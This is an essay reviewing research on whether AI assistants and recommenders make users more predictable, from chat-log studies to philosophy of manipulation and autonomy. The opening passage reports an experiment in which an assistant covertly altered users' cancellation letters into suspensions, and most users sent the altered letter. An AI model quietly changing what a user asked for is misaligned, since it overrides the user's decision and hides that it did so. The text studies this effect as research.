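Of the 60 people who got the altered letter, 45 sent it as a suspension, 7 sent a corrected version and 8 sent nothing. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, people with the altered letter felt no more strongly than people with the correct one that the assistant had questioned their decision. When the assistant openly objected instead, 47 to 60 per cent of people sent a letter, and every letter they sent was a cancellation. Among people who got the correct letter straight away, 88 per cent sent one.

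These figures show how an assistant can make its outdated picture of someone come true. A forecaster who knew only that participants had supported the startup might have predicted that they would send a letter keeping the investment open. That prediction would have been wrong for all 60 people with the correct letter and right for 45 of the 60 with the altered one.

Yet people's actions were harder to predict with the altered letter for a forecaster who knew how each group usually behaved. With the correct letter, 53 people cancelled and 7 sent nothing, an entropy of 0.52 bits. With the altered letter, people split 45, 7 and 8 across three outcomes, an entropy of 1.06 bits. Behaviour therefore moved towards the frozen model's forecast but also became more varied, which would make it harder for a retrained model to predict.

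Participants' stated intentions come closer to showing that the people themselves changed. Seventy per cent of those with the altered letter said they wanted to suspend rather than cancel, compared with 43 per cent with the correct one. But Yang asked them only after they had decided whether to send the letter, so some may have adjusted their answer to fit what they had done. The experiment also ended within minutes, so it can't show whether any change in their preferences lasted.

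### How people phrase their requests

Chat logs cover real users over longer periods than these experiments. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. They used only the first message of each session and separated the task from the wording around it. In "please write a Python program", for example, "please" is wording and the rest is the task.

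Among the 2,032 most persistent users, the number of different kinds of task a user had tried grew steadily, by about 0.65 per session, while the number of different wordings grew quickly at first and then very slowly. According to the curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted, a typical user had tried about 14 kinds of task after 20 sessions but only three or four ways of phrasing them.

This settling almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, which keeps the same people and messages, so it wasn't just a result of having more data or of some users leaving. Users also didn't converge on a common style. The average distance between different people's wordings stayed at about 0.16, while the distance between one person's successive wordings fell from about 0.11 to 0.08. A person's phrasing would probably have become easier to predict from their own history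 over time, but other people's histories would not have become more useful for predicting it.

Users also tended to reuse their early wordings. Among people who wrote "please" in at least one of their first five sessions, 29 per cent of later sessions contained it, compared with 2.5 per cent among everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases tested, later use was 6 to 49 times as frequent among people who had used the wording early as among those who had not. For an arbitrary letter and for a comma, the ratio was only a little over 2.

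The obvious alternative explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. This is Heckman's heterogeneity, and Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for it with a statistical model that gave each person their own rate of using each word. The association remained strong. But whether someone used a word early is also a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't really separate the effect of early use from a lasting tendency to use the word. Zhu and colleagues say that logs of this kind don't support causal conclusions.

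The study also included 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when the site added it. Each user's last few wordings with GPT-3.5 were nearly identical, but their first wordings with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early attempts differ from one another. This is consistent with the old phrasing being a habit tied to a familiar context. However, people chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task in mind.

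The study has no comparison between adaptive and fixed chatbots, so it can't show how much adaptation adds to ordinary habit formation.

### Model updates and the range of topics

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of the chatbot itself. They suspected a feedback loop in which a language model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to other people, and then learns from what those people write.

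Their mathematical version has one assistant and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The assistant gives weight λ₁ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the assistant's. People treat the assistant's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. If

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

the whole group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. If something like this happens in reality, the variety of what people write should shrink faster each time a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

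Qiu and colleagues tested this on the full WildChat collection, about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 people. They calculated the lineage diversity of the concepts in users' messages. Their main analysis covered only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

They used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden bend in a trend. In its simplest form, it fits the diversity D at time t with

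D(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date of an update. The slope is b before the update and b + c after it, so c measures the bend. If diversity falls by 0.001 a week before the update and by 0.003 a week afterwards, c is −0.002. The reasoning is that other influences, such as changes in who uses the site, usually build up gradually and so wouldn't bend the trend on that particular day. A school holiday that began in the same week could still do so, and Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence.

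On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates that could be studied. Other measures were less consistent. For the GPT-3.5 update of January 2024, only two of six combinations of measure and data showed a significant downward bend, and the trend in topic entropy bent upwards, though not quite significantly. Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

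These results pool many users, so they could reflect homogenization or a change in who was writing. Qiu and colleagues ran a second analysis on the most active 1 per cent of users to test whether each person's diversity was lower after more updates, controlling for the date, the language, how long the person had been using the site and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The result for the main measure was not quite significant, as chance alone would produce one at least that strong 7 per cent of the time.

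One of the two significant results was for topic entropy, the measure most closely tied to predictability. This result is the closest thing in these chat logs to evidence that updates made individuals more predictable.

This result does not yet show induced predictability. People wrote many of these messages in reply to the chatbot, so a new version that raised fewer topics could have narrowed their messages without changing their interests. Comparing only the opening messages of conversations, as Zhu and colleagues did, would reduce this problem.

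In one WildChat study, people varied their wording more when they moved to GPT-4, while in the other, the range of topics tended to shrink after updates. These findings don't necessarily conflict. The people who moved had knowingly chosen a different model, whereas the updates replaced one version with another under the same name. Wording and topics can also change independently, since someone might ask about fewer political issues while phrasing their questions in new ways.

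## Is a rise in predictability a sign of harm?

Even if an experiment showed that an AI system had made its users more predictable, it wouldn't follow that the system had harmed them. A complaint against the system needs four premises:

1. The user became more predictable.
2. The system caused this.
3. It did so by changing what the user wants, not what the user knows.
4. The change is bad for the user, or the user didn't agree to it.

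Log losses on probe choices can show that people became more predictable, and random assignment can show that the system caused it. Neither can show that the system changed what people want, or that the change was bad for them.

### New tastes and new information

A listener who has discovered a new band may make the same choices as one who has acquired a new taste, but an experiment can help tell them apart. Suppose a model predicts a set of probe choices with a log loss of 0.9 bits for people who spent a year with an adaptive music app, and 1.3 bits for people who spent it with a fixed app. Researchers then let everyone spend an afternoon sampling all the genres offered in the probe choices. If the loss for the fixed group falls to 1.0 bits and the loss for the adaptive group stays the same, most of the gap probably arose because the adaptive app's users knew more about the music. If the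 gap remains, a difference in taste is more likely.

But the afternoon could also change people's tastes. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) lists mere exposure among the ways AI systems alter preferences, because people tend to like a kind of content more when they see more of it.

### Harmless cases

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Luke, a heart patient who wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Suppose an app takes over the reminders, and Luke goes from taking his pills on 70 per cent of days to 98 per cent. The app has reduced the uncertainty about whether he will take them on a given day from 0.88 to 0.14 bits. But he wanted to take the pills all along, so the app didn't change what he wanted or what he knew was good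 for him.

A listener who has sampled many genres for years may discover bossa nova through an app and then play little else. She has become more predictable, perhaps only because she has found out what she likes. Even if the app helped create the taste, she may be better off with it.

Someone may also ask for a routine. If a man tells an assistant to get him running at seven every morning, it may eventually make him want to run, but he agreed to that. Such requests are probably common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control problem.

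### Harms that the measures miss

A system can also harm people without making them more predictable. Suppose a man used to open a betting app once a day, at nine in the evening, and now opens it in a random third of all hours, including at night. He is probably much worse off, but he has become less predictable, because the uncertainty about whether he will open the app in a given hour has risen from zero to 0.92 bits.

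A shop could move all its customers to more profitable tastes without making them more predictable. Suppose they used to choose evenly among four cheap brands of trainers, and the shop's app leads them to choose evenly among four expensive ones. On a menu of all eight brands, the entropy of each customer's choices is 2 bits before and after. A model frozen before the change would predict their choices much less accurately afterwards. That drop in accuracy would show that tastes had moved, but not that people were paying more for shoes that were no better.

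A study can miss a lasting change in a user's choices if it starts after the change. Suppose a viewer chooses calm news over angry commentary 80 per cent of the time, and a month with a new feed permanently reverses these shares. The entropy of her choices stays at 0.72 bits. The loss of a model frozen before that month would rise to 1.92 bits, but a study that began in the second month would find no change in either score.

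Engagement figures wouldn't reveal the problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well on such figures if the user stayed engaged.

### Is predictability a loss in itself?

Some writers object to people becoming more predictable even if nobody feels worse off. The Conversation's *AI is killing choice and chance* accepts that better predictions will make everyday life more efficient and pleasant, but argues that people will lose something significant to the extent that unpredictability is part of how they understand themselves and what they like about themselves.

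Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, makes a more political argument in Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019). She says technology companies competing to sell better predictions found they had to intervene in people's behaviour as well as observe it, a claim close to Russell's. In her view, such intervention takes away people's "right to the future tense", their ability to imagine a future for themselves and act on it now.

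The legal scholar Cohen (2013) argues that commercial surveillance, which continually adjusts to each person's behaviour, aims to produce "tractable, predictable citizen-consumers". She writes that democracy needs citizens who are uncomfortable enough to want improvements, and that a system that fits everything to their comfort may leave them unable or unwilling to seek any.

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger develop the case with a thought experiment about a worldwide network of sensors and software that gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest cost. The cheapest way to do this might be to give people tastes and expectations that are easy to satisfy. Everyone would be happy, but the system would have decided what made them happy. Frischmann and Selinger think it would be wrong to build this world, because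 free will matters apart from its effect on how people feel.

They put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer. He replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be a greater value than democracy, which he regards as a means to an end.

Another reply, probably the best one, is that predictability doesn't threaten freedom at all. Mill observes in *A System of Logic* that we don't feel less free when our close friends know what we will do. We may even resent it if they are unsure, as an honest man might if his friends wondered whether he would return a lost wallet. Mill thinks people are free as long as they could resist and change their habits if they wanted to.

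Defenders of the autonomy view can answer that a friend who predicts us hasn't usually made us predictable for profit. Frischmann and Selinger object above all to a world engineered to determine what people do. Mill's standard can also justify concern about predictable behaviour, because he noticed that people keep harmful habits after they stop enjoying them. By his account, someone who watches clips until two every morning and can't stop despite wanting to is unfree, and her predictability is a symptom of that.

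In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that autonomy requires being able to act for good reasons that fit one's wider commitments and plans. Autonomy in this sense doesn't depend on unpredictability. In his example, a feed shows Alice her friends' party photos until she feels dissatisfied with her evenings at home. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two for a band she only vaguely likes. By this standard, a woman who goes to choir practice every Tuesday because music matters to her is autonomous even though she is predictable. Someone who falls for a different advertisement every night may lack autonomy despite being hard to predict.

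### Manipulation and welfare

Others think the wrong is manipulation. On the standard accounts that Graff discusses, manipulation requires an intention or a manipulative attitude, which is hard to find in a recommender system. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, its employees may not have foreseen the effect, and attributing intentions to an algorithm is even more controversial. Graff therefore treats the wrong as a form of negligence, in which a company predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk when it could avoid doing so.

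Graff also considers a proposal that does not require intention. It counts an influence as manipulative only if its tendency to affect people in that way helps to explain why it occurs. A recommender that narrowed people's tastes could then count as manipulative if it did so because narrowing earned it more clicks, but not if the narrowing was a side effect. But he notes that it is often impossible to explain why a complex learning algorithm produced a particular output.

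Sunstein believes that welfare is what matters, and that people's own judgments are a good but imperfect guide to it. He and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge, which steers people without removing any options, should leave them better off "as judged by themselves", a standard that Luke's reminders clearly meet.

An influence can lead people to approve of it, as Sunstein acknowledges. In his example, Mary gets either a cheap health plan or a comprehensive one by default, and she will prefer whichever she gets. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing experiences, since people might be happy with either choice.

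Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a case in which a person comes to approve of a nudge that still seems illegitimate. A government nudges someone who wants to remain child-free into adopting, and the new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. An app that reshaped its users' tastes and left them content would raise the same objection.

One could require people's approval beforehand as well, but Pettigrew argues that this doesn't work either. Requiring prior approval would also rule out some good influences. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, likes to talk on his phone while driving until vivid warnings change his mind. He might well have objected to the warnings in advance.

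For the hard cases, Sunstein proposes examining welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves. For an app, researchers could compare users' sleep, spending and friendships with those of the control group. This would detect the harm from the betting app and the expensive trainers. Frischmann and Selinger would still object if a company had engineered people's tastes, even if every measure of welfare had improved.

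### When the measure becomes a target

If regulators or journalists started judging companies by how predictable their users were, companies could improve the figures without helping anyone, most easily by adding random items. Suppose a man watches only football clips, so the entropy of his viewing is zero. The app then replaces a fifth of his clips with random ones from nine other topics, which play automatically and count as views. The entropy rises to 1.36 bits, although his taste hasn't changed and the new clips don't interest him.

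Probe choices would expose this trick, because he would still pick football every time. But a company that designed its own test could offer him pairs of nearly identical football clips, which would make his choices look random. It could also use a model too simple to detect the patterns in his choices, or compare its app with a feed that narrows people's tastes even more. An outside body should therefore set the options, the model and the comparison feed before the test begins.

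Even a test run honestly could have bad effects if it became a target. A music app could keep its users unpredictable by preventing them from finding a genre they love. A penalty for predictability would also discourage Luke's reminders. It is safer to use the measure to decide which systems to investigate than to reward companies for a low score.

### From a warning to a finding

Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for changes in preferences. They define some "safe shifts", such as those that would happen under a random recommender, and flag for further investigation any system whose effects differ greatly from these. They accept that this will also flag harmless systems. Three kinds of evidence would help to decide which warnings are serious.

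**Later endorsement.** Researchers can tell users how the system changed their choices and ask what they think of the change. Pettigrew's discussion suggests asking whether they are glad the system influenced them, as well as whether they like what they now choose, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Disapproval is stronger evidence than approval. Ashton and Franklin cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered people's recorded preferences, and many participants then changed their views to match. An app that keeps telling someone she loves thrillers might have the same effect, so her approval proves little. If she says she wishes she had never started watching them, the app is unlikely to have caused that regret.

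**Ease of changing course** is close to Mill's test of freedom, and researchers can measure it. After people have used either an adaptive or a fixed app for a year, researchers could ask whether they want to change their viewing, and give those who do a month to try. Suppose half of each group wants to watch less football. If 60 per cent of them succeed in the fixed group and 30 per cent in the adaptive group, then 20 per cent of all fixed-app users and 35 per cent of all adaptive-app users wanted to change and failed. The comparison needs to include everyone in both groups because the app may also affect who wants to change. Barrier-to-Exit was an attempt to measure a similar difficulty from ratings alone, which don't record what people were trying to do. Repeating the test on neutral menus would show whether the obstacle was the feed or a lasting change in the person.

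**Ability to leave.** Frischmann and Selinger call for a "freedom to be off". Researchers can check whether users can turn off personalization, delete their profiles and take their playlists or contacts elsewhere. They can also measure how many users who say they want to quit are still using the service a month later. People may stay because all their friends use the service, even if they aren't content with it.

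If an adaptive app made people more predictable on neutral menus, and more of them wanted to change and couldn't, they would be worse off by their own judgment and less free by Mill's standard, so there would be grounds for complaint on both counts. If they were glad of the influence, doing well, and able to change course or leave, the remaining objection would be that the system had engineered their tastes or made them more predictable. Whether that is wrong in itself is a question about values, which more data on their choices couldn't answer.
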